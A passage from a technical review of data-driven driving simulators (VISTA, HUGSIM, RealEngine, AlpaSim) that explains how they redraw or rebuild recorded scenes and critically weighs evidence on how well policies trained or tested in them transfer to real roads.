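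None of these experiments included the most informative test, which would be to drive the van with a second policy trained on CARLA's raw images. Müller and colleagues compared the two policies only inside CARLA, where hiding the scene's appearance helped a great deal. The wheelchair experiment shows that raw images can work if the simulator copies the test site and varies the colours, but a slow drive down one corridor is little evidence of how a policy would cope with an unfamiliar street.

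Hiding the appearance also removes information that a driver needs. An image divided into road and not road shows no traffic lights or brake lights, and the van's reconstructed map rarely showed a traffic light in the right place. Hiding the appearance doesn't correct the behaviour of CARLA's traffic either. If simulated cars always stop at red lights, a policy can learn to rely on that even when it sees little of what the cars look like.

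## VISTA: training on recordings redrawn from new viewpoints

Most of the CARLA policies that reached a real road used a segmentation network to remove the appearance of the scene. VISTA, a simulator from MIT, keeps the appearance by redrawing images recorded on real roads from new viewpoints. The virtual car can be a metre to the left of the recorded one and pointing at the verge, so a policy can practise steering back from the edge of a road even though the human driver never went there.

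*Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of VISTA, which simulates one camera. *VISTA 2.0* added lidar and event cameras a year later.

### How VISTA redraws a frame

VISTA first moves the car. The policy outputs a path curvature $\kappa$, and over a time step $\Delta t$ at speed $v$ the car turns by $\Delta\theta$ and moves sideways by $\Delta\hat{x}$ and forward by $\Delta\hat{y}$:

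$$\Delta\theta=v\,\Delta t\,\kappa,\qquad \Delta\hat{x}=\frac{1-\cos\Delta\theta}{\kappa},\qquad \Delta\hat{y}=\frac{\sin\Delta\theta}{\kappa}$$

At 20 km/h and 15 images a second, the car covers 37 cm per step. At a curvature of 0.05 per metre, about the most that normal driving requires, it turns one degree per step. These equations leave out tyre slip and any delay between the command and the wheels. Slip hardly matters at this speed, because the sideways acceleration is only 1.5 m/s².

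VISTA runs the same calculation for the human's drive to find where each frame was recorded. It then picks the frame recorded nearest to the virtual car and calculates how far the car is from that spot and how much its heading differs.

The third step turns the image into a three-dimensional scene. A neural network trained on pairs of images taken side by side estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. VISTA uses these distances to place the pixels in space. The last step projects them back into an image from the virtual car's position.

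For a purely sideways move, the result follows from the camera formula given for CARLA. If the virtual car is $s$ metres to the left of the recorded one, a point at distance $Z$ ahead moves from column $u$ to column

$$u'=u+f\,\frac{s}{Z}$$

The camera in the first version had a 120-degree view and produced images 1,920 pixels wide, so $f$ is about 554 pixels. If the car is 1 m left of the recorded path, a kerb 5 m ahead moves 111 pixels to the right in the full-size image, while a tree 50 m ahead moves only 11. If the network wrongly estimates that the kerb is 6 m away, the kerb moves 92 pixels instead of 111. With a shift of 30 cm, the same mistake misplaces the kerb by less than 6 pixels. The redrawn images therefore get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path.

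Turning the virtual car does not require accurate distances, but it can bring into view things the camera never recorded. VISTA therefore gives the policy a narrower view than the recorded 120 degrees, so that the view can turn and still stay within the recorded image. Moving sideways can also expose a patch of road that a parked van hid from the camera. VISTA 1.0 fills such holes by blending the surrounding pixels. Amini and colleagues give its working range as 1.5 m in either direction along or across the road and 15 degrees of rotation. That is enough for lane keeping, since a car usually has less than 1 m of free space within its lane.

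These flaws could bias a policy. If the image smears on one side whenever the car has drifted, the smear is a cue for which way to steer. A real camera produces no such smears, so a policy that relied on them would fail to recover on the road. MIT's recovery tests on real cars are good evidence that this didn't happen much.

### The first version against CARLA

In VISTA 1.0, the policy was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for every step until it strayed more than 1 m from the recorded path, which ended the drive. The reward uses that path as the centre of the lane, so nobody has to label lane markings, but the person making the recording has to keep to the middle of it.

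Amini and colleagues recorded about an hour of driving for each type of environment, such as night, rain or rural roads. Training ended when the policy could drive 10 km without leaving its lane. Training took 10 to 15 hours, according to MIT News' *System trains driverless cars in simulation before they hit the road*. Policies learned more slowly at night than by day, but rain made surprisingly little difference.

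The researchers then put the policy on a Toyota Prius and drove it over more than 3 km of rural roads that were not in the recordings. The roads had no clear lane markings, and trees cast strong shadows on them. The car kept to 20 km/h, and the policy controlled only the steering. A test driver took over whenever the car left its lane.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies on images from CARLA. Those that saw only ordinary CARLA images did not transfer to the road. Domain randomisation, which varied the weather, the sun's position and the colours of roads and buildings, produced a policy that needed an intervention every 220 m. A policy that learned from CARLA's steering commands but also saw real images during training needed one every 700 m. The VISTA policy needed none in over 10 km. A policy that averaged one intervention every 700 m would be very unlikely to go that far without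 one by luck.

However, the policies also learned in different ways. The CARLA policies copied correct steering commands, with extra images from artificially shifted viewpoints, while the VISTA policy used reinforcement learning to learn from its own mistakes. Some of its advantage may come from this training method rather than from the realistic images. A fairer comparison would use the same reinforcement learning in both simulators.

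The best of the other policies learned to copy human steering from real recordings, also with shifted viewpoints. In a separate test, the researchers started the car at an angle or off to one side and gave it five seconds to return to the middle of the lane. The VISTA policy succeeded more than twice as often as the imitation policy. Both learned from real images, so the difference can't be due to CARLA's graphics.

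### Adding lidar and event cameras

A lidar's beams sweep out rings of points centred on the sensor. Simply shifting a recorded set of points to the new position doesn't work, because the rings would still be centred on the old one. Some points would also shine through objects that now stand in front of them. VISTA 2.0 handles this in four steps:

1. It converts the shifted points into an image in which each pixel's position gives a beam's direction and its value gives the distance.
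2. It compares every point with its neighbours and deletes it if they are nearer on average, since something probably hides it.
3. A neural network fills the gaps between the remaining points, which gives a complete image of distances.
4. VISTA reads off the distances in the directions of the real sensor's beams and converts them back into points in space.

The network in the third step learned from gaps filled by simple interpolation. It gives smoother results than interpolation and runs about 100 times faster, but it has no information about what was really in the gaps.

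An event camera doesn't take whole pictures. Each pixel reports separately when its brightness changes, up to more than 10,000 times a second. VISTA derives these reports from ordinary video. It estimates how things move between two frames, draws the missing moments in between, and produces an event at a pixel whenever

$$\left|\ln I(t)-\ln I(t-\Delta t)\right|\ge c$$

where $I$ is the pixel's brightness and $c$ is a threshold that varies randomly to imitate sensor noise. Researchers can therefore simulate an event camera from recordings made without one. But the original video has only about 30 frames a second, so almost all of the simulated timing is an estimate.

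### Imitation against training on redrawn views

The 2021 experiment was an early direct test on a full-size car, a Lexus RX 450h. The team recorded about three hours of driving by day and night, in sun and rain, and on urban and rural roads. For each of the three sensors, they compared a policy that learned to imitate the human driver from the original recordings with one trained in VISTA.

This time VISTA trained the policy by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It placed the virtual car at a random position and angle and let a simple controller steer it back. The controller used privileged observations (the car's exact position and the path), while the policy learned to choose the same steering from the sensor data alone. Ross and colleagues' DAgger also supplies expert answers in unusual situations, but its policy drives into those situations itself, whereas most of VISTA's came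 from random starting positions.

In the open-loop test, the imitation policy had a lower error than the VISTA policy in 17 of 18 combinations of sensor and driving conditions. With the camera in daylight, the typical error in curvature was about 0.0025 per metre for the imitation policy and about 0.0055 for the VISTA policy. This is expected, because imitation training minimises this same error.

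The closed-loop results showed the opposite. The crash rates in the table are averages over the six driving conditions, and a crash means moving more than 2 m from the human driver's path. The car started the recovery test 2 m from the centre of the lane, with its heading turned by 30 degrees.

| Sensor | Simulated crash rate, imitation | Simulated crash rate, VISTA | Recovery, imitation | Recovery, VISTA |
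|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7% | 0.2% | 27% | 90% |
| Lidar | 62% | 31% | 16% | 83% |
| Event camera | 68% | 21% | 0% | 90% |

The imitation policies tended to drift slowly off the road, an example of the covariate shift that Ross and Bagnell analysed. At 20 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the road's direction moves sideways 10 cm a second, or a metre in ten seconds. comma.ai, which builds driver-assistance software, found the same reversal with its own redrawing simulator. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), the policy with the lowest open-loop error failed the closed-loop tests.

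The crash rates alone would be weak evidence, because the VISTA policies were tested in the simulator where they were trained. They had no such advantage in the road test, where each policy drove three trials on a test track, for a total of 45 km. The camera and lidar policies from VISTA still did much better than their counterparts trained by imitation. Three trials per policy are few, but the recovery rates differ so widely that chance is an unlikely explanation.

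### The event-camera shortcut

Training in VISTA did not at first solve the event camera's problems. When a car turns, the whole scene sweeps across the image, so the events show how the car is turning. In ordinary driving, the right steering is usually close to the current steering, so a policy can predict it quite accurately from that movement without learning where the road is.

An open-loop test does not expose this shortcut, because a human did the steering and the policy only has to infer it. In a closed loop, the policy infers its own last command and repeats it, so a car that is going straight when a bend begins carries on straight. KE:SAI's policies that maintained their current speed had a similar problem. The shortcut comes from the sensor and the regularity of good driving, so policies that imitate real recordings learn it too.

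To remove it, the researchers made VISTA steer the virtual car in a random direction for a single step, for example to the right when the road went left. The privileged controller then supplied the correct steering, and VISTA put the car back and continued. In these examples, the movement of the image no longer predicts the correct steering, so the policy has to find the road.

On the real car, the imitation policy needed an average of 28 interventions, the policy from ordinary VISTA training needed 18, and the one trained with random steering needed 6.5. Three trials per policy are enough to show a difference this large. The same training data would be hard to collect on a real road because somebody would have to steer the wrong way repeatedly.

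The event-camera policy still drove poorly. If the policies shared the 45 km evenly, its 6.5 interventions per trial would mean one every 300 to 400 m. Its steering was also about eight times jerkier than the camera policy's, and it weaved along straight roads. *VISTA 2.0* attributes its weaker performance to the sensor, which cannot detect a road edge parallel to the car's movement.

### Overtaking other cars

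In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) added a second car to the redrawn scenes. They placed a 3D car model with a random shape, colour and surface finish on the road, and lit it to match the scene's average colour. A neural network then adjusted the car's appearance to blend it into the photograph. The simulator is therefore partly hand-made, though people only have to model the cars and not the streets.

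The policy learned to overtake another car through reinforcement learning on about 30 minutes of recordings from an indoor garage and an hour from rural roads. It received a reward for staying in its lane and for passing the other car, and a penalty for coming too close. It had a memory of earlier images, which it needed to judge the other car's motion. The simulator set both cars' speeds, so the policy only had to steer. The other car followed its own path and did not react.

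In 1,000 simulated attempts on rural roads, about 17% ended in contact, mostly slight sideswipes. On the real road, the safety driver took over in 3 of 63 trials, or 5%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the simulator counted even the slightest overlap between the cars, while the safety driver judged when to take over. The starting positions also differed. The higher rate in simulation therefore doesn't by itself show that the simulator is too pessimistic.

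All three interventions happened when the car overtook a moving vehicle from the right. If interventions were spread at random over the 63 trials, this would happen about 11% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. But the smallest gap between the cars was also narrower on that side, at 0.74 m compared with 1.41 m on the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the camera had turned slightly since they calibrated it for the simulator. A turn of one degree is enough to shift the apparent position of an object 5 m ahead by 9 cm. Realistic images don't prevent this kind of error, because an image can look realistic even when the objects in it are slightly out of place.

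Wang and colleagues examined one intervention in detail. The policy had steered around the other car, but after that car left the front camera's view, the policy cut back in too early, apparently because its memory did not reach back far enough. They suggest adding cameras at the sides.

### An outside check in Estonia

The University of Tartu has used VISTA for testing rather than training. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen trained six steering policies on 460 km of human driving. They tested each on a narrow gravel rally track at up to 40 km/h, and then in VISTA with a recording of the same track.

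The policies that needed more interventions on the road also crashed more often in the simulator, with a correlation of 0.875. The best policy averaged 1.7 interventions per session and had no simulated crashes, while the worst averaged 4.7 and had three. The agreement is encouraging, but with only six policies, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99. Balesni and colleagues also used the recording that gave the highest correlation. This was a sensible choice because its weather and vegetation were closest to those of the road tests, but it probably makes the agreement look better than it would with a recording picked in advance.

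Results also varied much less in the simulator than on the road. One policy needed seven interventions in one road session and one in each of the other two, but it crashed once in every simulated session. Balesni and colleagues mention sun and raindrops on the camera as sources of variation between real sessions. Every VISTA session used the same recording and therefore had the same weather.

### What redrawing costs and leaves out

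VISTA requires little manual work because nobody has to build the streets, and a few hours of driving were enough for each MIT experiment. Camera recordings of thousands of kilometres of road take up several hundred gigabytes. MIT CSAIL, which developed VISTA, offers the code as a free download. MIT News' *Researchers release open-source photorealistic simulator for autonomous driving* reports that version 2.0 simulates its sensors in real time. For a camera with 30 frames a second, that is close to CARLA's speed but thousands of times slower than the fastest kinematic simulators.

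Recorded traffic in VISTA moves only when the virtual car does, because VISTA chooses frames by position rather than time. If the virtual car stopped, the recorded cars and pedestrians would freeze, and if it drove at half the recorded speed, they would move at half speed. This doesn't matter for a policy that only has to stay on an empty road, which is most of what the MIT tests required. But the recorded traffic can't teach a policy when to brake for a pedestrian. Inserted cars can move independently, though they need a script or policy of their own.

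VISTA also keeps the lighting of the original recording. In *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained lane-keeping policies in VISTA on two hours of recordings from different seasons and times of day. On the real car, most interventions happened between about 3 and 4 pm, when the low sun tended to shine straight into the camera. One sharp bend was especially difficult because snow at the roadside reflected the light. VISTA can't change the sun's position, so getting more examples of such glare requires more recordings.

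A single frame also doesn't show what is behind a hedge or around a corner, so the virtual car can't turn off the recorded route or move far out of its lane. Amini and colleagues suggest joining several recordings at junctions. Rebuilding the whole street in 3D from many frames would let the car move farther from the recorded path, but would require more computation before training starts.

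## HUGSIM, RealEngine and AlpaSim: recordings rebuilt as three-dimensional scenes

VISTA redraws a single recorded frame, so it has to fill in whatever that frame doesn't show. Other frames from the same drive often show what is missing. For example, a patch of road hidden behind a parked van comes into view once the recording car has moved on. HUGSIM, RealEngine and AlpaSim combine all the frames of a recording into one three-dimensional scene. They can draw that scene from places where no camera was and at any moment of the recording, so the traffic keeps moving even when the policy's car stops.

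### Fitting a scene to recorded images

A program can store such a scene in two ways. A neural radiance field is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density, a measure of how much light the point blocks. Gaussian splatting uses millions of ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a size, an orientation, a colour, and an opacity that fades from its centre.

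Both methods colour a pixel by following its line of sight into the scene and adding up what lies along it, from front to back:

$$C=\sum_{i}c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th Gaussian (or of the $i$-th sampled point in a radiance field) and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity along this line of sight, between 0 and 1. The product is the share of light from that Gaussian or point that gets past everything in front of it. If a line of sight passes through a thin hedge with an opacity of 0.3, then a car with an opacity of 0.9, and ends at a solid wall, the hedge supplies 30% of the pixel's colour, the car 63% and the wall 7%.

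To build the scene, the program draws it from the camera position of a recorded frame, compares the result with the real frame, and adjusts the Gaussians slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times for all the frames. This procedure does not guarantee that the Gaussians end up in the right places. A piece of road surface that floats half a metre too high can still produce the right pixels from every recorded position, and the error shows only when the camera moves elsewhere.

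A radiance field is slow to draw because the program has to run the network for many points along every line of sight. On the same consumer graphics processor, the splatting method in *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drew 89 images a second, while NeuRAD, a radiance-field method, drew 2.6.

Moving objects have to be fitted separately from the street. A moving car is in a different place in every frame, so it would leave a smear if the program fitted it as part of the street. Instead, the program puts a box around each vehicle in each frame and fits the vehicle's Gaussians in coordinates that move with the box. It can then move the vehicle to another lane or leave it out. This method assumes that the object keeps its shape, so pedestrians, whose arms and legs move, tend to come out blurred in HUGSIM.

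The self-driving company Waabi presented UniSim, an early closed-loop simulator of this kind, in 2023. It used radiance fields to render camera images and lidar scans from wherever the policy had driven the car. Zhou and colleagues note that its code is not public, which limited its use as a shared test.

### What each simulator rebuilds, and how the traffic reacts

HUGSIM, from Zhejiang University, Huawei and the University of Tübingen, needs only camera images. Existing recognition networks supply the boxes and the labels for road, cars and buildings, so nobody has to add them by hand. The simulator offers more than 70 scenes from four public collections of recordings, with over 400 traffic scenarios. The recordings usually show other vehicles from only one or two sides, so HUGSIM can also insert more than 100 cars photographed from all sides. It detects a crash into a wall or a hedge by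 counting the Gaussians inside the box of the policy's car.

In the easiest scenarios, there are no other cars or they replay their recorded movements. In medium ones, they follow the intelligent driver model if the recording comes with a detailed map and otherwise hold a constant speed. In the hardest scenarios, some cars attack the policy's car. An attacking car predicts where the policy's car is heading, generates a set of physically drivable paths, and picks the one that comes closest to a collision with it without hitting anybody else. Such a test can expose weaknesses quickly, but a policy's crash rate among attackers can't be used to estimate its crash rate among ordinary drivers.

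*RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds both camera images and lidar scans from nuPlan recordings. The recorded camera positions were too imprecise for a sharp reconstruction, so RealEngine first corrects them by aligning lidar scans from different moments. This cut the squared pixel error by more than half. Inserted vehicles are triangle meshes, because splatted ones look wrong from close up, and an image-generating network adjusts their light and shadows to match the street. The other cars can replay the recording, make dangerous moves such as a sudden lane change, or each run their own driving policy.

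AlpaSim is open-source software from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its renderer, policy, traffic and physics run as separate programs, so it can render one scene while the policy plans for another. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim places the virtual cameras at the car's current position, renders their images, passes them to the policy, and moves the car with a vehicle model. It uses a separate ground mesh and map to detect collisions and departures from the road, so these checks do not depend on image quality. NVIDIA says AlpaSim came with about 900 rebuilt scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours of driving. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, though NVIDIA plans to add traffic models that react.

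All three simulators need little manual work, since recordings replace the artists who build CARLA's towns. They mainly require computation. RealEngine draws 30 camera images or 15 lidar scans a second on one professional graphics processor. HUGSIM draws 89 images a second, which gives a policy with six cameras about 15 steps a second. Each scene must also be reconstructed before a policy can drive in it, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how long that takes.

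All three simulators still face the problem of modelling how vehicles move. HUGSIM uses the kinematic bicycle model, and Zhou and colleagues describe the $L$ in its steering equation as the length of the car. If the code uses the full length instead of the distance between the axles, HUGSIM's cars turn too widely, as GPUDrive's do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RealEngine's vehicle model leaves out tyres, suspension, slopes and slippery roads. A wet street in RealEngine therefore has the same grip as a dry one, even if it looks realistic.

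### The NAVSIM score

RealEngine and HUGSIM both judge policies by versions of the score from NAVSIM, which tests one plan at a time. The original score is

$$S=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no collision) falls to 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user, and DAC (drivable area compliance) falls to 0 if it leaves the road. Both multiply the rest of the score, so either failure reduces the total to 0. EP is the car's progress compared with a rule-based planner's, TTC (time to collision) measures whether the car keeps a safe margin from other vehicles, and C measures comfort. In 14 sequences that Jiang and colleagues used, the human drivers never crashed or left the road. They scored 68.3% for progress, 92.9% for safe margins and 100% for comfort, so their total was 83.8 out of 100.

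This score does not cover traffic lights. NAVSIM's second version adds them, along with lane keeping, driving direction and more comfort terms, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* explains.

HUGSIM's version, the HD-Score, leaves out progress at each step because Zhou and colleagues consider the rule-based planner an unreliable standard. Instead, they multiply the average score over the drive by the share of the route the car completed. *Argus* (2026) notes that researchers now calculate the HD-Score in two ways. The official version scores the plan the policy outputs at each step, while the other scores the path the car actually drives. If a policy outputs a plan that would clip a parked car but corrects it half a second later, it loses points only under the official version, so results from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

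### A gap of one per cent

Jiang and colleagues tested whether policies respond to rebuilt sensor data as they do to real data. They took two policies trained only on real recordings, TransFuser and DiffusionDrive, and ran each on the original camera images and lidar scans from NAVSIM sequences, then on RealEngine's reconstructions of them. The scores of the resulting plans differed by an average of 0.98% for TransFuser and 1.07% for DiffusionDrive. For both policies, the difference was slightly under 1% when only the camera images were replaced and about 0.5% when only the lidar scans were.

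So the two policies apparently got nearly the same information from the rebuilt street as from the real one. In examples from Jiang and colleagues, DiffusionDrive's planned paths on the real and rebuilt streets also almost coincide. But the test was easy for the reconstruction because it was open-loop, so the images all came from the recorded positions, where the program had fitted the scene to real frames.

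The score is also rather insensitive to small differences between plans. If a plan avoids crashes, stays on the road, keeps its distance and is comfortable, only its progress can change the score. A 1% difference in score then corresponds to about two percentage points of progress. A plan that ran 30 cm further to the left could get the same score.

Jiang and colleagues also counted only sequences with a score above zero. Their published averages imply that this left 12 of the 14. If a policy had scored 80 on the real images of one more sequence but driven off the road on the rebuilt ones, the gap would have been 100%, and counting it would have raised the average to nearly 9%.

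When the same policies drove in a closed loop, their scores fell by much more than 1%. DiffusionDrive dropped from 69.5 to 61.3 and TransFuser from 69.1 to 57.9, while ST-P3 and VAD lost 12 and 13 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to plans that changed from one step to the next, so that small errors built up until the car left the road. Ross and Bagnell's analysis of covariate shift predicts this buildup of errors, which would probably happen on a real street too. But the images also get worse as the car drifts from the recorded path, and without a real closed-loop drive for comparison, nobody can say how many of the lost points this caused.

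In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took real drives by an NVIDIA policy through 138 intersections and 75 winding stretches of road, rebuilt each one, and had the same policy drive it again in closed-loop simulation, using a simulator that NVIDIA identifies as AlpaSim. For each drive, they recorded the smallest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. The simulated and real values had a correlation above 0.9 for both measures.

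They then used cheap simulated drives to sharpen an estimate of real performance. The method starts with the average from the $n$ real drives and corrects it by how unusual those drives look in the simulator compared with $k$ further simulated ones. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^{2}\right)$$

where $F$ is the real measurement and $\rho$ is its correlation with the simulated one. For the closest distance at intersections, $\rho$ was 0.995, and 138 real drives with 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. The simulator does not have to be accurate for this to work. If it made every gap look a metre too wide, the correlation would be just as high, and the method would cancel the error out.

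A high correlation is limited evidence of realism, because much of it can come from differences between places. At a busy intersection, other cars come close in both reality and the reconstruction, whatever the policy does. The same policy also drove both times, so the simulated car was unlikely to stray far from the recorded path. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to averages and say that it may not capture safety-critical behaviour, so the result does not show that AlpaSim reproduces rare crashes.

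### Away from the recorded path

Image quality off the recorded path is difficult to measure because no real photographs from there exist. Zhou and colleagues used the kernel inception distance, which compares a set of rendered images with a set of real ones using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. For the road surface, HUGSIM scored 0.039 from viewpoints on the recorded path and 0.196 from viewpoints shifted sideways, as in a lane change. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since even a perfect image from another lane would differ from the photographs taken on the recorded path.

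HUGSIM includes a rule that keeps each short stretch of road nearly flat. Without it, the score from shifted viewpoints worsened to 0.249, and lane markings bent visibly. But on the recorded path, the version without the rule matched the real photographs slightly better, so an engineer who tested only there would have chosen the worse simulator. A policy trained in that simulator could learn to follow lane markings that curve where the real ones are straight.

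*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a video generator that can replace AlpaSim's usual renderer, measured the decline over whole drives. NVIDIA's engineers let policies drive in AlpaSim, replayed their paths through both renderers, and sorted the clips by their average distance from the recorded path. The two renderers produced similarly realistic video close to the recorded path, but farther away the reconstructed video got worse rapidly while the generated video stayed much more stable. Both renderers drew the same paths, so unusual viewpoints alone can't explain the difference.

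AlpaSim deals with this by setting a limit on distance from the recorded path. *Argus* reports that a 2026 driving challenge in AlpaSim kept the car within 4 m of the path on either side, a little more than the width of a lane. In its own tests, NVIDIA counts a crash only if the car is within 4 m of the path when it happens, so a policy that swerves 5 m off the path and then hits something is not counted as crashing.

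RealEngine's scenes degraded noticeably when the viewpoint shifted 3 m to either side. To extend the usable area, Jiang and colleagues used a video generator to produce plausible views from the neighbouring lanes and refitted the scene to those views as well. The results look far better, but the added detail is a guess at what was there.

These measurements cover errors in the images, but not how much those errors change a policy's decisions. A blurred tree may have no effect, while a slightly displaced kerb may have a large one. To measure the effect, engineers could record the same street twice, driving in a different lane each time. They could then rebuild the scene from one recording, render it from the positions of the other, and compare the policy's plans on the rendered and real images.

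### Which lidar errors change the plan

In *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues at Waabi and the University of Toronto compared driving decisions based on real and simulated lidar at recorded positions. They rebuilt recorded scenes with the same map and movements of all road users, and simulated the car's lidar. They then ran a complete driving system on both sets of scans. For each pair, they compared the objects it detected, the movements it predicted, and where it planned to be a few seconds later.

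Their basic simulator sends out straight rays and registers a point wherever a ray first hits something. A real lidar is less tidy:

- The returning light weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. Weak pulses, for example from dark or steeply angled surfaces, produce no point at all.
- A pulse can hit a leaf or a window and then something behind it, which gives two or more echoes.
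- Bright reflective surfaces, exhaust fumes and fog produce points where there is no solid object.
- The sensor takes about a tenth of a second to turn once. At motorway speed, a car travels 3 m in that time, so it can look stretched or shortened.

To find out how much each effect matters, the researchers used the real scan to correct the simulated scans one effect at a time. For instance, they could remove points that the real lidar had missed, or copy in only the multiple echoes. If a correction brought the two plans closer together, that effect had been causing part of the gap.

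The most important effects were the motion blur of other vehicles, multiple echoes, the reflectivity of materials, and the accurate shape of other road users. In one example, the driving system failed to detect a vehicle because the simulator left out the multiple echoes, and then planned an unsafe path. Standard lidar simulators often model neither multiple echoes nor motion blur. Distortion from the recording car's own movement is easier to handle because a driving system that knows its own motion can correct for it, whereas it first has to estimate the speeds of other cars.

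Manivasagam and colleagues also found that the usual measures of detection quality poorly predicted how much the plan would change. Missing a car in a distant side street lowers the detection score but may not affect the plan, while a small error in the position of the car in front might. This is a good reason to judge a simulator by the policy's output. Copying points from real scans only works where a real scan exists, so researchers can use it to find faults in a closed-loop simulator but not to fix them.

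### Training inside rebuilt scenes

Zhou and colleagues used HUGSIM to test three policies that had learned by imitating recorded drives. When another vehicle blocked the way, the policies often still predicted free road ahead, probably because recordings of good driving almost never show a car whose path is blocked. They also tended to swerve at the last moment when they could have slowed down early. A policy could practise such situations in a rebuilt scene.

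Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, trained a camera policy in this way by reinforcement learning. They selected risky clips with dense traffic from recorded drives and built a separate splatted scene for each. The policy, which had already learned from human driving, chose a sideways and a forward movement for every half second, and a kinematic bicycle model moved the car. To keep the driving human-like, they alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation of real drives.

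The policy lost points for hitting a moving road user or a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from that path's direction. Any of these also ended the drive immediately, because the images usually became noisy afterwards and would have harmed training.

This rule makes the policy less likely to learn from faulty images, but it also means the policy can learn only to avoid large deviations, not to recover from them. The policy also cannot learn to negotiate with other drivers, because the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. The penalty for hitting a moving road user affects only how the policy accelerates and brakes, so it does not teach the policy to steer around a car.

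In rebuilt scenes that it had not trained in, the policy collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation. However, the test scenes used the same kind of renderer and replayed traffic as its training scenes, and the imitation policies had never trained in such scenes. VISTA's policies had a similar advantage in their simulated crash tests, and only results from a test track showed that they were better.

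Later work has made this kind of training require less computation. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai, using drives that its policy made in AlpaSim. Collecting the drives and training the policy took about 36 GPU-hours, and the finished policy takes 42 milliseconds per frame on a consumer graphics processor. The paper also tests the policy in HUGSIM and in Odyssey, another simulator with rebuilt scenes, where a policy that depended on quirks of AlpaSim's renderer should do worse. These tests would not reveal errors that all three simulators share. Neither openpilot's use in real cars nor a good score in these tests can replace a road test of the adapted policy.

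### Do different simulators rank policies alike?

Developers often use a simulator to choose between policies, and for that purpose it only has to rank them correctly. KE:SAI's open policy, whose staged training guards against shortcuts, ran on six benchmarks with the same weights. It has 68 million parameters and trained in under a day on eight server processors. KE:SAI reports that, without tuning for a particular benchmark, the policy matches the best published policies that also learned purely by imitation. In AlpaSim it outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, two much larger driving models from NVIDIA. Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion parameters and learned from 80,000 hours of driving.

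The six results show that one policy can do well in several simulators without special preparation. They don't show that the simulators rank policies in the same order, because KE:SAI compares its policy with the best rival on each benchmark, and that rival may differ between benchmarks. The policy's training data also included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, so AlpaSim was not entirely new to it.

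NVIDIA's engineers compared rankings more directly by running four policies in 501 AlpaSim scenes, once with images rendered from the rebuilt scenes and once with images generated by OmniDreams. The policies ranked in the same order both times, which the engineers take as direct evidence that the generated images are a faithful stand-in for reality. But three of the four policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and, as expected, fewer cameras led to more incidents. If the order of those three was predictable, only the fourth policy's place was uncertain, and the two rankings would have matched by chance one time in four.

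Changing the traffic can matter more than changing the images. The table gives the closed-loop scores of four policies in RealEngine with three kinds of traffic.

| Policy | Replayed traffic | Dangerous moves by others | Several policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 61.3 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| TransFuser | 57.9 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| VAD | 53.0 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| ST-P3 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 |

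ST-P3 scores lowest with replayed cars but clearly beats VAD in the other two settings. Each setting had only 14 to 21 test cases, so a single crash can shift a score by several points, and TransFuser's narrow lead in the last column could be due to chance. VAD's 24-point fall is less likely to be. Rankings also reversed in HUGSIM, where a camera-only version of TransFuser did best in the easy scenarios, with an average HD-Score of 0.53 against 0.49 for the policy UniAD, but UniAD scored higher against the most aggressive attackers, 0.14 to 0.08.

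The two simulators' results matched in one comparison. VAD scored well below the TransFuser policy in both with replayed or no traffic, although the policy versions were not identical.

Replayed traffic may also have influenced a ranking in AlpaSim. In a separate test on 574 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 6.9% of drives, and NVIDIA's newer policy, built from the OmniDreams generator, had one in 4.2%. Most of these were rear collisions, which occurred in 5.3% of drives with Alpamayo 1.5 and 3.0% with the newer policy. Frontal collision rates were almost the same, at 1.0% and 0.9%. If the cars behind were replaying a recording, they could not brake for a slower policy. On a real road, many of those drivers would have braked, and the two policies might have been almost equally safe.

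## Comma.ai and Waymo: simulators that generate video with learned world models

A rebuilt scene contains only what one drive recorded, so its images get worse as the policy's car leaves the recorded path. A driving world model avoids this limit because it doesn't store any particular street. It is a neural network that learns from a very large number of recorded drives what usually comes next. The network takes the last few seconds of video and the car's next movement, and generates the next frame:

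$$o_{t+1}\sim p_\phi\left(o_{t+1}\mid o_{t-k},\dots,o_t,\,a_t\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$ (or a set of camera images and lidar points), $a_t$ is the action and $\phi$ are the network's learned weights. The symbol $\sim$ means the network draws the new frame at random from a range of possible ones, so the same situation can continue differently each time it is run. The new frame becomes part of the input for the next step, which closes the loop.

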